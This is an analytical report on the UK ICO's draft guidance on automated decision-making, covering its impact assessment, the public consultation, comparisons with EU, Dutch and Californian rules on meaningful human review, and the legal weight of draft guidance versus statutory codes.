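The ICO also examined employers' practice in a report, Recruitment Rewired, which it published alongside the draft. According to the summary in Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026), many employers with automated tools were probably making solely automated decisions without adequately telling candidates, and several did not know or acknowledge that they were making such decisions. That is a good argument against a minimal update, since an employer that does not recognise its own automated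 decision-making has no reason to look up the safeguards.

### Four options and one deciding factor

In the draft impact assessment that accompanied the text, the ICO rated four ways of updating the guidance red, amber or green on each of five "critical success factors". Strategic fit is how well an option serves the aims of the government and the ICO, including innovation and individual rights. Deliverability is whether organisations can follow the guidance and regulators can enforce it. The other factors are the confidence of the public and of regulated organisations, the management of risks such as bias and legal challenge, and the scale of the overall impact.

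| Option | Strategic fit | Deliverability | Confidence | Risk | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Make only the essential changes | Red | Green | Red | Red | Red |
| 2. Update the UK GDPR guidance but not the law enforcement guidance | Amber | Green | Amber | Amber | Amber |
| 3. Update both and clarify the key concepts | Green | Amber | Green | Green | Green |
| 4. Do the same, add detail on stages of automation and commission a review | Green | Red | Green | Green | Green |

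The ICO chose option 3. It committed to clarifying what a decision is, what makes human involvement meaningful, which effects are significant and what the safeguards require. The public could comment on the UK GDPR guidance, but the ICO would show the law enforcement part only to selected stakeholders. Option 2 would have involved no public consultation.

The ICO says option 3 had the most green ratings and the fewest red ones, but in its table option 3 ties with option 4 on greens, with four each, and with option 2 on reds, with none. The ratings for options 3 and 4 differ only on deliverability. In its comments, the ICO preferred option 4 on other factors, crediting it with the "highest confidence and trust" and "best practice" in managing risk. The three-colour scale has nothing above green, so those advantages did not affect the ratings.

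The ICO therefore based its choice on workload. Option 4 would have needed more staff and more time, and the ICO feared that small organisations would struggle with technical recommendations. These worries were reasonable for a regulator that was already late, but they mostly concern the review, which would have surveyed technical and organisational measures for complying with the rules, including services sold by third parties. The ICO gave no separate reason for leaving out the stages of automation, and it did not assess an option that included the stages without the review.

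The stages would have addressed the question that gives controllers the most trouble, because Option 4 was meant to describe varying degrees of human involvement and give "clear direction" on which are meaningful. For lenders, the guidance might have listed four arrangements in order: an officer decides before seeing the score, an officer decides with the score on screen, the system decides unless an officer objects, and the system decides alone. The first and last are already easy to classify, but clear direction on the middle two would have meant that many lenders didn't need a legal opinion.

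Such a scale would not have separated real review from rubber-stamping, though, because it classifies a process by its design rather than by what reviewers do. The manager who only glances at the red candidates is at the same stage of automation as a colleague who reads every application. The ICO would still have needed its criteria for the individual reviewer, and some employers would probably have treated being at the right stage as proof of compliance.

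The appraisal also began after the ICO had committed to guidance in its June 2025 strategy, so the four options differ only in how extensive that guidance would be. The ICO did not consider in the appraisal whether more audits of employers would have achieved more than any of these options.

### Counting the costs and benefits

In its draft impact assessment, the ICO tries to separate the effects of the guidance from those of the Act. An employer that must now offer human intervention bears the cost of doing so because of the law, whatever the ICO publishes. The guidance itself takes time to read, which the ICO values at £111 per organisation, assuming each reads it once. It also estimates that about 44,000 UK businesses use ADM, so their total cost would be roughly £4.9 million.

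The ICO's summary table lists savings of £4.7 million a year on legal advice as a benefit. But according to a footnote elsewhere in the document, those savings come from the legislation, "not from ICO guidance". Excluding them, the ICO estimates a cost for the guidance but no monetary benefit.

The ICO still expects a net gain, mainly because fewer people would suffer harm from faulty or unfair decisions. Yet it rates the guidance's contribution to reducing harm as "low", since that depends on how organisations apply the law. The gain it attributes fully to the guidance is greater certainty for businesses. At a cost of £111 each, businesses would not need much extra certainty to break even, so a net gain is plausible, but the figures do not establish it. The ICO asked respondents for better evidence and promised a revised assessment with the final text.

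### Two months for comments

The ICO's consultation policy, published in March 2025, draws on the Gunning principles, the English courts' rules for a fair consultation (ICO, 2025). They require a public body to consult while its proposals can still change, give enough information and time for a proper response, and consider the responses conscientiously. The ICO says it will not ask about matters on which it has already taken a final view. Its consultations typically last six to 12 weeks.

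The ADM consultation ran for 59 days, in the lower half of that range. People could fill in an online survey or email a submission (ICO, *ADM Guidance Consultation*, 2026). The questionnaire began with two sections about the respondent and their organisation, then covered general and specific views on the draft, the respondent's experience, opinions on the impact assessment, and the costs and benefits to the organisation.

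The specific questions followed the structure of the law. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO consults on automated decision-making, including profiling* reports that the ICO asked whether respondents agreed with its definitions of a decision, a significant decision and a solely automated one. It also asked about its examples of lawful bases and about each safeguard. Such questions show a regulator which passages people dislike, but are less likely to reveal something missing from the draft, such as workload, unless respondents raise it themselves.

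### The Dutch and EU procedures

The AP allowed about half as long. Its consultation on meaningful human involvement ran from 6 March to 6 April 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority opened consultation on tools for meaningful human intervention*. That is shorter than the ICO's usual minimum of six weeks, and it gives a works council or a small charity little time to agree on a position. But the AP published its final text that July, about three months after the consultation closed.

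EU guidelines are drafted differently because many authorities have to agree on them. A group of experts from the national authorities prepares a text, and the EDPB adopts a first version by vote. The board then usually invites comments for several weeks, the experts revise the text, and the board votes again. Article 70 of the GDPR requires the board to consult interested parties "where appropriate" and to make the results public. The authorities have already compromised on the text before outsiders see it, so a substantial change may mean renegotiating it.

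The Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, followed much the same sequence for its guidelines on automated decisions. It adopted the first version on 3 October 2017, took comments until late November and adopted a revised version on 6 February 2018.

| Consultation | Opened | Closed | Length | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on automated decisions | October 2017 | November 2017 | About 6 weeks | February 2018 |
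| AP guidance on meaningful human involvement | 6 March 2025 | 6 April 2025 | 31 days | July 2025 |
| ICO guidance on recognised legitimate interests | 21 August 2025 | 31 October 2025 | 71 days | Published |
| ICO guidance on ADM | 31 March 2026 | 29 May 2026 | 59 days | Due winter 2026 |
| ICO call for evidence on AI agents | 8 October 2026 | 20 November 2026 | 43 days | None planned for the call itself |

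The time allowed for comments explains little of the difference in speed. After the comments came in, the Working Party took about ten weeks to finish its guidelines, and the AP took about three months. The ICO had spent six months on its ADM guidance by the end of November. It has more to revise, including the law enforcement guidance, and is also preparing a statutory code on the same subject.

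### Who responds, and who can read the responses

In its policy, the ICO acknowledges that people who respond to consultations select themselves and may not represent everyone concerned. It often alerts industry bodies, trade associations and civil society groups to consultations that might interest them. These organisations have staff who can read a long draft and answer questions about lawful bases, but someone refused a loan by an automated system probably has no such help.

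The ADM consultation was aimed more at professionals. The ICO wrote the draft for data protection officers, compliance staff and technical leads, though it said it was happy to hear from everyone. It planned to update its guide for the public on decisions made without human involvement "in due course", so members of the public could comment on the draft for organisations but not on a new version of their own guide.

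According to a government survey that the ICO cites, 91% of UK adults have concerns about computers making important decisions without human input, but few of them are likely to have filled in the consultation questionnaire. The ICO's research on attitudes to recruitment partly fills this gap, because researchers can seek out people who would never respond to a consultation. But it covers only one use of ADM, and participants who understood little about the technology could hardly have commented on the wording of the five criteria.

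Some employers will also be missing from the consultation, because those that do not realise they use automated decision-making have no obvious reason to respond. The regulator will have to persuade them in the final text that the guidance applies to them.

This is hard to check for the ADM consultation because the responses are not public. The ICO's policy is to publish responses by default, but on the consultation page it said only that it "may" publish those from organisations, or a summary. Its list of response summaries covers some consultations but does not yet include ADM. The ICO may be waiting for the final text. It has published both a summary of responses and the final guidance for recognised legitimate interests (ICO, 2025).

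Until then, outsiders depend on respondents to publish their own submissions, as campaign groups sometimes do. Open Rights Group's *ORG response to ICO enforcement procedural guidance* (2026), written for a different ICO consultation, argues that the regulator should judge its enforcement action by whether it makes the law effective and protects people's rights. Anyone can also request responses under freedom of information law, although the ICO may withhold confidential material. The AP, by contrast, has published a summary of the comments on its draft.

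### The final text and the statutory code

Before the consultation opened, the ICO's *Technology* page gave spring 2026 as the date for the final guidance on automated decision-making. That date was unrealistic, since the consultation ended on 29 May. In August, Arnold & Porter still expected the final text that summer, but the schedule now gives winter 2026.

The statutory code will follow by a more formal route. The Act lets the Secretary of State require the ICO to prepare codes. Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* (2026) reports that ministers used this power in regulations made on 16 April 2026 and laid before Parliament on 21 April. The regulations took effect on 12 May under the negative procedure, so neither House had to vote for them. UK Parliament's *Data Protection Act 2018 (Code of Practice on Artificial Intelligence)* (2026)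 records that two scrutiny committees considered them about a week later.

The regulations leave most of the code's content to the ICO. In a letter to a House of Commons committee, summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data* (2026), Ian Murray, the minister responsible, said the government did not define AI because there is no agreed definition and it wanted to leave the ICO free to decide what to cover. The code must give guidance on children's data, and it will not cover the intelligence services.

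The ICO must consult on the code, whereas consulting on the guidance was optional. An independent panel will also review the code, except on matters of national security, before it goes to Parliament. Arnold & Porter expect the code in 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account, so respondents who lose an argument over the guidance have good reason to make it again in the code consultation. A bank that rebuilds its review process around the March draft may have to revisit that process when the final guidance appears and again when the code does.

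In January 2026 the technology and business secretaries asked the ICO to produce a plan by the end of May for enabling safe innovation with AI. The ICO (2026) published its answer on 29 May, the day the ADM consultation closed, and made the code one of its priorities for the next 12 months.

### Evidence on AI agents

AI agents can plan and carry out a task in many steps, using other software to do so. The draft's examples mostly involve one system and one decision, which makes it easier to say where a human should be involved. The ICO ran a call for evidence on agents from 8 October to 20 November 2026. A call for evidence comes earlier than a consultation on a draft, and the regulator uses it to ask how things work before settling on a text.

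The document is nonetheless fairly specific about the law. For each of its six themes, which include transparency, accountability and ADM, the ICO describes the challenge, its current expectations and the evidence it wants. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, notes that the document is not binding but indicates where the regulator is likely to set limits. The answers will inform both the statutory code and guidance.

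*UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) counts 30 requests for evidence. Eight concern transparency and five concern automated decision-making. One of those five is about how logging can support lawful decisions made in several stages. Separate survey questions cover adoption and barriers, including whether uncertainty about data protection has delayed or stopped projects.

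The request about logging matters for human review. Suppose an employer's AI agent searches for candidates, discards those who seem unlikely to accept the salary, ranks the rest and gives a recruiter a shortlist of ten. The recruiter may read all ten applications carefully, but has no part in rejecting the people the agent discarded. Without a log of that earlier step, neither the employer nor the ICO could tell that a solely automated decision had been made.

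The ICO concedes that many of these problems will need technical solutions as well as policy. That gives the companies that build agents considerable influence, because they know what their systems can record. On its *Next steps* page, the ICO had already invited organisations to send evidence on agents for the code and promised workshops with industry.

The ICO says on its *Have your say* page that the responses will show where it can be clearer "before we publish the final version of the guidance". If that includes the ADM guidance due this winter, the ICO has left itself very little time to use the responses. Detailed rules on agents are more likely to appear in the code than in the guidance.

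## What changes between the draft and the final text?

The ICO has not yet published its final guidance on automated decision-making, so nobody outside the regulator knows which comments it will accept. Three other sets of rules have gone from draft to final text: the EU guidelines of 2018, the Dutch guidance of 2025 and California's regulations of 2025. The two European regulators kept their main positions and changed some details. California's regulator gave up a large part of its proposed scope.

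### The EU guidelines of 2018

The Article 29 Working Party's final guidelines on automated decisions kept the draft's basic rule, but small edits affected which decisions Article 22 covers. The final text repeated the warning against fabricated human involvement word for word, and still required a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. When the Working Party finalised these guidelines, along with guidance on other subjects, the law firm Taylor Wessing told its readers that "not much has changed", which is a fair description of the basic rule.

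| Subject | Draft, October 2017 | Final text, February 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Status of Article 22 | A general prohibition, stated briefly | A general prohibition, with reasons |
| What a reviewer considers | "all the available input and output data" | "all the relevant data" |
| What is missing from an automated loan decision | "meaningful human input" | "prior and meaningful assessment by a human" |
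| Threshold for a significant effect | "more than trivial" and worthy of attention | "only serious impactful effects" |
| Contract exception | Necessity "should be interpreted narrowly" | An employer with too many applications may need an automated first sift |

The final text both narrows and widens what a reviewer must consider. The Article 29 Working Party's draft required a loan officer to look at everything the system had used and produced, possibly hundreds of entries, but did not require her to look at anything else. The final wording lets her ignore irrelevant entries but requires her to consider a relevant letter that never entered the system. The ICO's 2026 draft refers to the data and factors "on which the decision was based", which is closer to the wording the Working Party abandoned in 2018.

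The new loan example is stricter than the old one because it replaces "input", which could describate almost any human contribution, with an assessment, which requires judgement. The word "prior" also excludes a check made after the bank has sent its refusal. The Article 29 Working Party also began to call the human's role in making a decision "involvement" instead of "intervention", the word Article 22 uses for the safeguard after a decision. It did not do so consistently, and the AP still called its 2025 guidance *Meaningful Human Intervention*, although it is mainly about what happens before a decision.

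The edits to what counts as a significant effect favoured organisations. The Article 29 Working Party's draft said that Article 22 covered three credit decisions: renting a city bike for two hours on holiday, buying a kitchen appliance on credit, and getting a mortgage for a first home. The final text leaves out the bike and the appliance and lists decisions about credit, health services, jobs and education. It also leaves out the draft's example of a customer whose phone is cut off because he forgot to pay the bill before going on holiday. A company that automates many small decisions would have had far more to do under the draft.

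The draft stated that significant effects "may be positive or negative", but the final text does not. This deletion had less effect than it might have had, because the AP has since inferred from the Amsterdam rulings on Uber and Ola that even a decision in a driver's favour can fall under Article 22.

The Working Party also narrowed what it treats as profiling. In the draft, classifying people by age, sex or height could count as profiling even if no one wanted to predict anything about them. In the final text, it depends on the purpose of the classification, so a shop that counts its customers by age group for statistics is not profiling them.

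Employers gained most from the changes to the contract exception. In the draft, the Article 29 Working Party accepted that automation could make decisions faster and more consistent, but warned that these advantages were not always enough to make it necessary. In the final text, it replaced this discussion with the example of a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications. It also specified that a less intrusive alternative rules out automation only if the alternative is "effective". An employer with 30,000 applications can now argue that reading them all by hand would not be an effective alternative.

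The Working Party tightened one duty to inform people. The draft called for "meaningful" information from controllers, while the final text requires enough detail for people to understand the reasons for the decision. But the Working Party also added that the right of access in Article 15 covers the envisaged consequences of the processing "rather than an explanation of a particular decision". The Court of Justice took a different view of the same article seven years later, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

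### The dispute over the word "right"

The Working Party called Article 22 a prohibition from the start, and some respondents wanted it to reconsider. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2017), a think tank with corporate members, asked it to treat Article 22(1) as a right that individuals invoke rather than a direct prohibition. The wording offers some support for this, since the article gives people "the right not to be subject to" certain decisions and is in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights.

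The Article 29 Working Party rejected this reading and explained why at much greater length than in the draft. It added a sentence saying that the word "right" does not mean the article applies only "when actively invoked", but it did not name anyone who had argued that it does. An annex to the final text gives further reasons.

The best argument that Article 22 prohibits certain automated decisions comes from Recital 71, which states that such decisions "should be allowed" where a law authorises them, a contract requires them or the person has explicitly consented. This permission would be unnecessary if the decisions were already lawful until someone objected. Article 22's position in the chapter on rights proves little because, as the Working Party also pointed out, other articles in that chapter, such as Articles 13 and 14, impose duties that a controller must fulfil without being asked.

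Another of its arguments is weaker because it overlooks timing. The Working Party reasoned that if Article 22 were a right to object, an objection would require human intervention. A controller relying on contract or consent must provide that on request anyway, so, it argued, those exceptions would achieve nothing. But a loan applicant who objected in advance would get a human decision from the start, whereas under the contract exception the bank could refuse her automatically and have someone look at the case later. The exception would still save the bank work if most applicants never asked for a review.

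The Court of Justice confirmed the prohibition in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, so the think tank's argument failed a second time. It is less clear which smaller arguments succeeded. SCL's *Article 29 Working Party* (2018), a news item for technology lawyers, noted that the revised guidelines took account of the comments and difficulties people had identified, "or at least some of them".

### The Dutch guidance of 2025

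The AP's consultation left a better record of what people asked for. PPC Land (2025) reports that the regulator released a five-page summary of the responses on 3 June 2025, about seven weeks before the final guidance. The respondents included public bodies, companies, trade associations, foundations and academics, but the AP did not say who made which comment.

Several respondents wanted the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) to define the other terms in Article 22, especially "decision" and "significantly affects". Some asked about human intervention after an automated decision, which the draft had mentioned only as a related use. The final guidance left the definitions open. In its press release, the AP said it would work that year on what "significantly affected" means and on what people must be told about automated decisions. Respondents who had wanted help with explanations in spring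 2025 got draft guidelines on them in April 2026. The consultation on that draft has since closed, according to Digital Policy Alert.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens did accept a request for more attention to AI literacy, the EU AI Act's term for the knowledge and skills people need to use AI systems properly. The March draft does not use the term, but according to Digital Policy Alert, the July text requires assessors to have adequate AI literacy. The practical difference may be small for employers that followed the draft, which already proposed training on how the algorithm works, how often it makes mistakes and which groups it flags more often.

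Several respondents also asked the AP to clarify the legal status of the document. In its press release, the AP described theText as practical help and education for organisations, which suggests that it was not creating new obligations. Yet Digital Policy Alert's summary of the same guidance repeatedly uses verbs such as "requires", "mandates" and "demands". An insurer that gives its assessors too little time could conclude from the press release that it had ignored advice, or from the summary that it had broken a rule.

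Other comments would have made the guidance longer and more demanding. Respondents described "selective automation bias", where an assessor follows the algorithm for one group of people but relies on their own judgement for another. They also wanted the AP to discuss assessors' tendency to assume that the information they see is complete. For example, a loan officer who sees two missed payments on her screen may not consider that they could belong to someone else. Respondents suggested an escalation procedure for assessors who doubt an algorithm, and an option to record their disagreement with it. Some argued that the algorithm should not give the assessor a finished decision and that a human should be involved earlier, whereas the draft said that checking a finished output is generally less meaningful but can be enough if the analysis is thorough.

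Many respondents worried about who would take the blame. One recommended that larger organisations make a senior person responsible for algorithmic decisions, and train managers as well as assessors. Others warned of "policy washing", in which political choices are built into technology and nobody answers for them. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' summary also raises the question of whether organisations can make demands of the companies that develop their systems, a problem its March draft had hardly touched. A small employer may agree that coloured scores influence its recruiters, but if the supplier will not change the screen, the employer can only accept it or find another tool.

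These requests are hard to reconcile because each bias, design feature or management duty added to the guidance improves its advice on organising reviews but makes it harder for a company to tell whether its decisions are solely automated. The AP kept the four-part structure, so the final guidance is still more useful to people who design reviews than to those who have to classify decisions.

One named respondent, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), published its view that human intervention must be "active, informed, empowered, and accountable", and that the mere presence of a human is not enough. The AP agrees with most of this, but had already said so in the draft. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a Dutch government notice, calls the guidelines "the result of a public consultation". This overstates the respondents' influence,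 since the AP had settled the structure and main ideas before consulting them.

### California's narrower trigger

California's rules on automated decision-making technology are binding regulations, unlike the two European texts. The California Privacy Protection Agency wrote them under the state's consumer privacy act and can enforce them. Its board adopted them on 24 July 2025, the state's Office of Administrative Law approved them in September, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing, jobs or healthcare, have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part of the rules.

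The agency's formal proposal of November 2024 covered far more technology than the final text does.

| | Proposal, November 2024 | Final text, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | Executes a decision, or replaces or "substantially facilitates" human decision-making | Replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making |
| Meaning of the quoted phrase | The output is a key factor in a human's decision | The business uses the output to decide without human involvement |

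The narrower trigger made the meaning of "human involvement" decisive, so the agency defined it. The human reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A loan officer who clicks "confirm" on every score fails this test, so the bank's technology is covered under both the proposal and the final text. The change affects applicants whose loan officer reads the whole file and has the authority to approve the loan, but still gives the score more weight than anything else. The proposal would have covered these applicants because the score was a key factor in the decision. The final text does not give them the rights that apply when the technology is covered, including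 advance notice and, subject to exceptions, the chance to opt out.

Those applicants might be better protected in the EU, where the SCHUFA ruling can apply even when a human takes the final decision. California's proposal was close to that position, but its final text is closer to the ICO's draft. The final text requires less expertise than the ICO's draft, since a reviewer must be able to interpret the system's output but need not understand its logic. It also requires the reviewer to consider any relevant information, which is more than the ICO's fifth criterion requires if read literally.

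Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, had pressed the agency to narrow the rules. They argued that a definition based on facilitating decisions would cover ordinary software that helps staff, and that compliance would be expensive. Governor Gavin Newsom also urged the agency in April 2025 to avoid unnecessary costs and harm to innovation. Unions and privacy groups wanted to keep the wider definition because otherwise an employer could escape the rules by adding a nominal human reviewer.

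The agency adopted the narrower trigger that business wanted, saying it would make the rules simpler to implement. The three conditions partly address the unions' concerns, since a reviewer who only clicks a button does not count. They do not help a worker whose manager reviews the evidence properly but is still swayed by a biased score, as many participants in the recruitment experiments were.

### What a comparison can show about influence

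Comparing the draft with the final text shows what a regulator changed, but not why. The Working Party needed the agreement of many national authorities, any of which could have asked to remove the city bike example. The AP discussed its draft with other European regulators as well as the public, and the AI Act's provisions on AI literacy gave it a reason to mention AI literacy even if no respondent had.

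The three records also have different gaps. In the EU case, there is at least one named organisation whose argument was rejected in the final text, but no published list matches comments to changes. The AP published the requests without the names, so readers cannot tell how many companies wanted clearer definitions. California's record is the fullest because state law requires an agency to summarise and answer every objection and recommendation about its proposal. Even there, an official answer gives only the agency's stated reasons and cannot show how much a letter from the governor influenced the agency compared with hundreds of other comments.

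Comparing the draft with the final version can also miss influence. Supporters of the prohibition may have helped the Working Party to resist pressure for change, but an unchanged text doesn't show whether they had any effect. The comparison also can't show whether a company persuaded a regulator's staff before they published the draft.

California made the largest change, but its rules were the only binding ones, so we can't tell from these cases whether regulators give way more readily on binding rules than on guidance. Businesses do have more reason to fight a rule that an agency can enforce directly, but California's politics or its unusually broad first proposal could also explain the change. The European cases suggest only that once a regulator has publicly committed itself to a reading of the law, it will probably keep that reading and make concessions in its examples and thresholds.

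### Disputes over the ICO's draft

The arguments about the ICO's draft are harder to follow because the ICO has not published the responses. We mostly don't know what businesses told it, although their lawyers have commented in public. Slaughter and May said the ICO's broad view of significant effects will bring more businesses within the rules. On this point, the final EU guidelines were easier on organisations than the EU draft.

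The Electronic Privacy Information Center in the United States published a summary of its response on 2 June (EPIC, 2026). It mainly objects that the guidance covers only significant decisions with no meaningful human involvement. It fears this leaves a "massive loophole" when a person acts solely on the system's conclusion.

The draft already covers the case EPIC describes, because the ICO treats rubber-stamped decisions as solely automated. The objection applies more strongly to reviewers who weigh the output but rely on it heavily, the group that California removed from its rules.

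The ICO can do little to change the scope of Article 22A. Parliament limited the article to decisions without meaningful human involvement, and a regulator cannot extend a statute through guidance. The ICO could make the test for meaningful involvement harder to pass, for example by requiring reviewers to look beyond the system's own data. Ministers could go further by using their power under Article 22D.

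EPIC also thinks the ICO underestimates how hard it is for people to challenge a decision. They must find the right procedure, gather evidence and wait, perhaps without housing or food support. Some decisions cannot be put right, as when an employer has already given the job to someone else. The ICO could respond without any change in the law, for example by recommending that employers complete reviews before filling a post, which would help a rejected candidate more than a good explanation a month later.

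The draft sets conditions for using children's information to influence their choices or behaviour. EPIC replies that no conditions could make manipulating children acceptable, and it wants the ICO to reject any use of automated decision-making on children. The Article 29 Working Party faced a similar question in 2018, because Recital 71 states that such decisions should not concern a child, while Article 22 does not mention age. It decided that the recital was not an absolute prohibition. Controllers should not, as a rule, rely on Article 22's exceptions to justify such decisions about children, but might do so where necessary, for instance to protect a child's welfare.

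A complete ban would be simple to apply, and it would prevent a games company from arguing that its methods of keeping children playing meet the conditions. But it would also prevent automated decisions that benefit children, such as immediately blocking an adult's suspicious messages to a child, if blocking them counted as a significant decision about that child. The ICO could address much of EPIC's concern by explicitly excluding manipulation and keeping an exception for decisions that protect children.

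EPIC's broadest criticism is that the ICO assumes automation makes important decisions more efficient, effective and fair. EPIC argues that constantly reviewing and correcting mistakes cancels out much of the gain. It accepts that human reviewers are also biased and make mistakes, but argues that a human can explain their reasoning and be held liable. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens was less confident about this in its March draft, noting that human decision-making is not always better or more transparent.

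The ICO acknowledges in its draft that profiling will always have some margin of error, and EPIC asks how many people wrongly denied work or housing would be acceptable. No single number would be right for every kind of decision, but a lender can measure how often its system wrongly refuses people and publish that rate alongside the rate for its loan officers. The ICO could ask for that comparison in the final guidance without deciding how many wrongful refusals are too many.

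## What legal weight does draft guidance carry?

Guidance is not law, so even if the ICO's final guidance did ask lenders to publish how often their systems wrongly refuse people, a lender would not break the law merely by ignoring the request. A draft carries even less weight, because the regulator is still asking whether the text is right. Yet in March 2026 the ICO told employers that it expected them to follow guidance that was still open for consultation. Whether employers must comply depends on where each requirement in the draft comes from.

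### From statutes to speeches

| Text | Who must follow it | Must a court consider it? | Is a breach itself unlawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Everyone it covers | Yes | Yes |
| Judgment | The parties, and lower courts in later cases | Yes, if a higher court gave it | Disobeying an order is; otherwise the breach is of the statute as the court reads it |
| Binding regulation | Everyone it covers | Yes | Yes |
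| Statutory code | Nobody, but the regulator must take it into account | Yes, if relevant and in force at the time | No |
| Final guidance | Nobody | EU guidelines, probably; ICO guidance, no fixed duty | No |
| Draft guidance | Nobody | No | No |
| Regulator's report or speech | Nobody | No | No |

Statutes can apply to companies abroad. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) points out that the UK GDPR covers companies with no presence in the UK if they offer AI-enabled services to people there or monitor their behaviour. A judgment ranks below a statute because Parliament can change the law that a court has interpreted, but the court's reading prevails until Parliament does so. Binding regulations, such as California's rules or any that UK ministers make under Article 22D, have the force of law unless a court finds that their makers exceeded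 their powers.

The statutory code on AI and ADM, which the ICO has yet to produce, will carry some legal weight without being binding. Under section 127 of the Data Protection Act 2018, in *Part 5 The Information Commissioner* (2018), failing to follow a code does not of itself make anyone liable to legal proceedings. But either side can use the code as evidence, and a court must take any relevant provision into account, as must the ICO when it carries out its data protection functions. This explains how the government could call the planned code both non-binding and "authoritative", according to Beyond the Vote (2026). A bank may depart from the code, but it will need to persuade a judge that its own method satisfies the statute.

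Section 127 applies only to questions about a time when the relevant provision of the code was in force. Suppose a bank refuses a loan in December 2026, the code takes effect in 2027, and the applicant's claim reaches court in 2028. The judge has no duty to consider the code, though she may still find its reasoning useful.

Ordinary ICO guidance falls outside section 127, so a UK court gives it as much weight as its reasoning deserves. A company can follow the guidance and still lose in court, as a High Court ruling on a gambling operator's use of personal data for marketing shows. The court applied a three-part test of consent that took account of the person's subjective state of mind. Reed Smith's *2025 UK data protection cases overview* notes that neither the UK GDPR nor the ICO's guidance expressly included these considerations. The operator obtained permission to appeal in March 2025.

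### Non-binding guidelines in the EU courts

The leading EU case concerned Salvatore Grimaldi, whose illness was probably on a European list of occupational diseases. The list was only a recommendation, as Verfassungsblog (2024) explains, and a labour tribunal in Brussels asked the European Court of Justice what effect it had. The court's *Judgment of the Court* in case C-322/88 held that Grimaldi could not derive rights from recommendations, but that national courts were "bound to take them into consideration", especially where recommendations supplemented binding law or helped to interpret national measures implementing them.

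A judge must therefore consider a recommendation but may decide against it. In an opinion for the European Court of Justice in case C-911/19, an Advocate General, who advises the judges, considered national measures that implement non-binding EU guidelines. Such measures raise the question of whether a national court that doubts a guideline's validity must refer the matter to the EU court, or may disregard the guideline because it was never binding. Hubkova (2021) describes a Bulgarian banking dispute, *BT v Balgarska Narodna Banka*, as another chapter in the same "saga" about whether courts can review such texts and whether they must consider them.

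The *Grimaldi* duty probably extends to the EU guidelines on automated decisions, which also supplement binding law. The duty is harder to apply to the AP's guidance, which is a national text, and harder still to a consultation draft, because its authors have not settled on it.

Companies have trouble challenging non-binding texts directly. Meta asked the EU's General Court to annul an EDPB opinion on "consent or pay", the practice of making users either accept targeted advertising or pay a fee. The *Order of the General Court (Tenth Chamber) of 29 April 2025* (2025) held that the opinion could not be challenged. The opinion had no binding legal effects on third parties, as MLex's *Meta's appeal against EU privacy watchdogs' 'consent or pay' opinion rejected* (2025) reports. Meta had pointed to words such as "should" and "should not", but the Court read these passages in context as a call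 for careful consideration, not a general condemnation of the practice.

Barczentewicz, in *Meta v EDPB and what really needs to change in the GDPR*, calls this "quasi-legislation without accountability". He argues that national regulators often treat the EDPB's views as mandatory, but the EU courts won't review them directly because they are labelled "non-binding". He adds that any indirect review will probably come too late. He has a point about timing, because a company may have to ignore the guidance and fight the resulting fine before a court examines the guidance. But the order also helps companies, because if the opinion binds nobody, a regulator that fines a company for ignoring it has to prove a breach of the GDPR itself.

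### "Must", "should" and "could"

The ICO chooses its verbs to show which parts of its guidance are law. In *Must, should, could*, it explains that "must" refers to a requirement in legislation or binding case law. "Should" refers to what the ICO expects organisations to do to comply effectively, unless they have a good reason not to. An organisation may take another approach if it can demonstrate that this also complies. "Could" introduces an option or example. These definitions apply only in guidance that says it uses them.

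On these definitions, a bank must offer human intervention to an applicant its system has refused, because Article 22C requires it. An audit trail of the system's key decision points is at most a "should". A bank without one needs another way to show that its reviewers can trace an error. The GDPR already requires controllers to demonstrate that they comply, so the "should" adds less to the bank's burden than it might appear to.

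A "must" in the guidance reflects the ICO's interpretation of the law, which could be wrong. If a court later finds that the statute does not impose the duty, the bank never had that duty, however firmly the ICO worded the guidance.

### Two versions of the same guidance

The ICO published the draft online in March but kept the previous version available as a PDF, which it will withdraw once it finalises the new text. In the draft's introduction, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the ICO tells organisations to read the new chapters for the law, its interpretation and its recommendations, but does not say which version to follow in the meantime.

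The final guidance, the older PDF, describes an article that has been replaced. The newer version covers the law in force but is still a draft. According to the PDF, an employer that automatically screens job applicants needs one of three exceptions, whereas according to the draft it needs a lawful basis and four safeguards. The draft is right, but only because Parliament changed the law in Articles 22A to 22D. Where the Act did not change the law, the PDF still records the ICO's last settled position.

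The old version also remains the better guide to older decisions, because the new articles do not cover them. An employer defending a rejection from January 2026 will have to argue about the old Article 22, and may need the PDF of the old version after the ICO has taken it down.

Both versions of the guidance kept their status when the regulator changed. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, with the same role, responsibilities and powers, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). It still uses the abbreviation ICO, now short for Information Commission's Office.

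### "We expect employers to follow this guidance"

This sentence from the ICO's recruitment report refers to the draft guidance on automated decision-making and to guidance on recruitment and selection. The ICO was still inviting employers to disagree with the draft, and they could not yet follow the recruitment guidance because the ICO had not published it.

Although the report was not a draft, it has no more legal force than one. It may be better evidence of what the ICO thinks, because the ICO presented its findings as finished. The ICO's report on online advertising has a similar status, since the ICO describes it as applying "existing law and ICO positions" to new technology.

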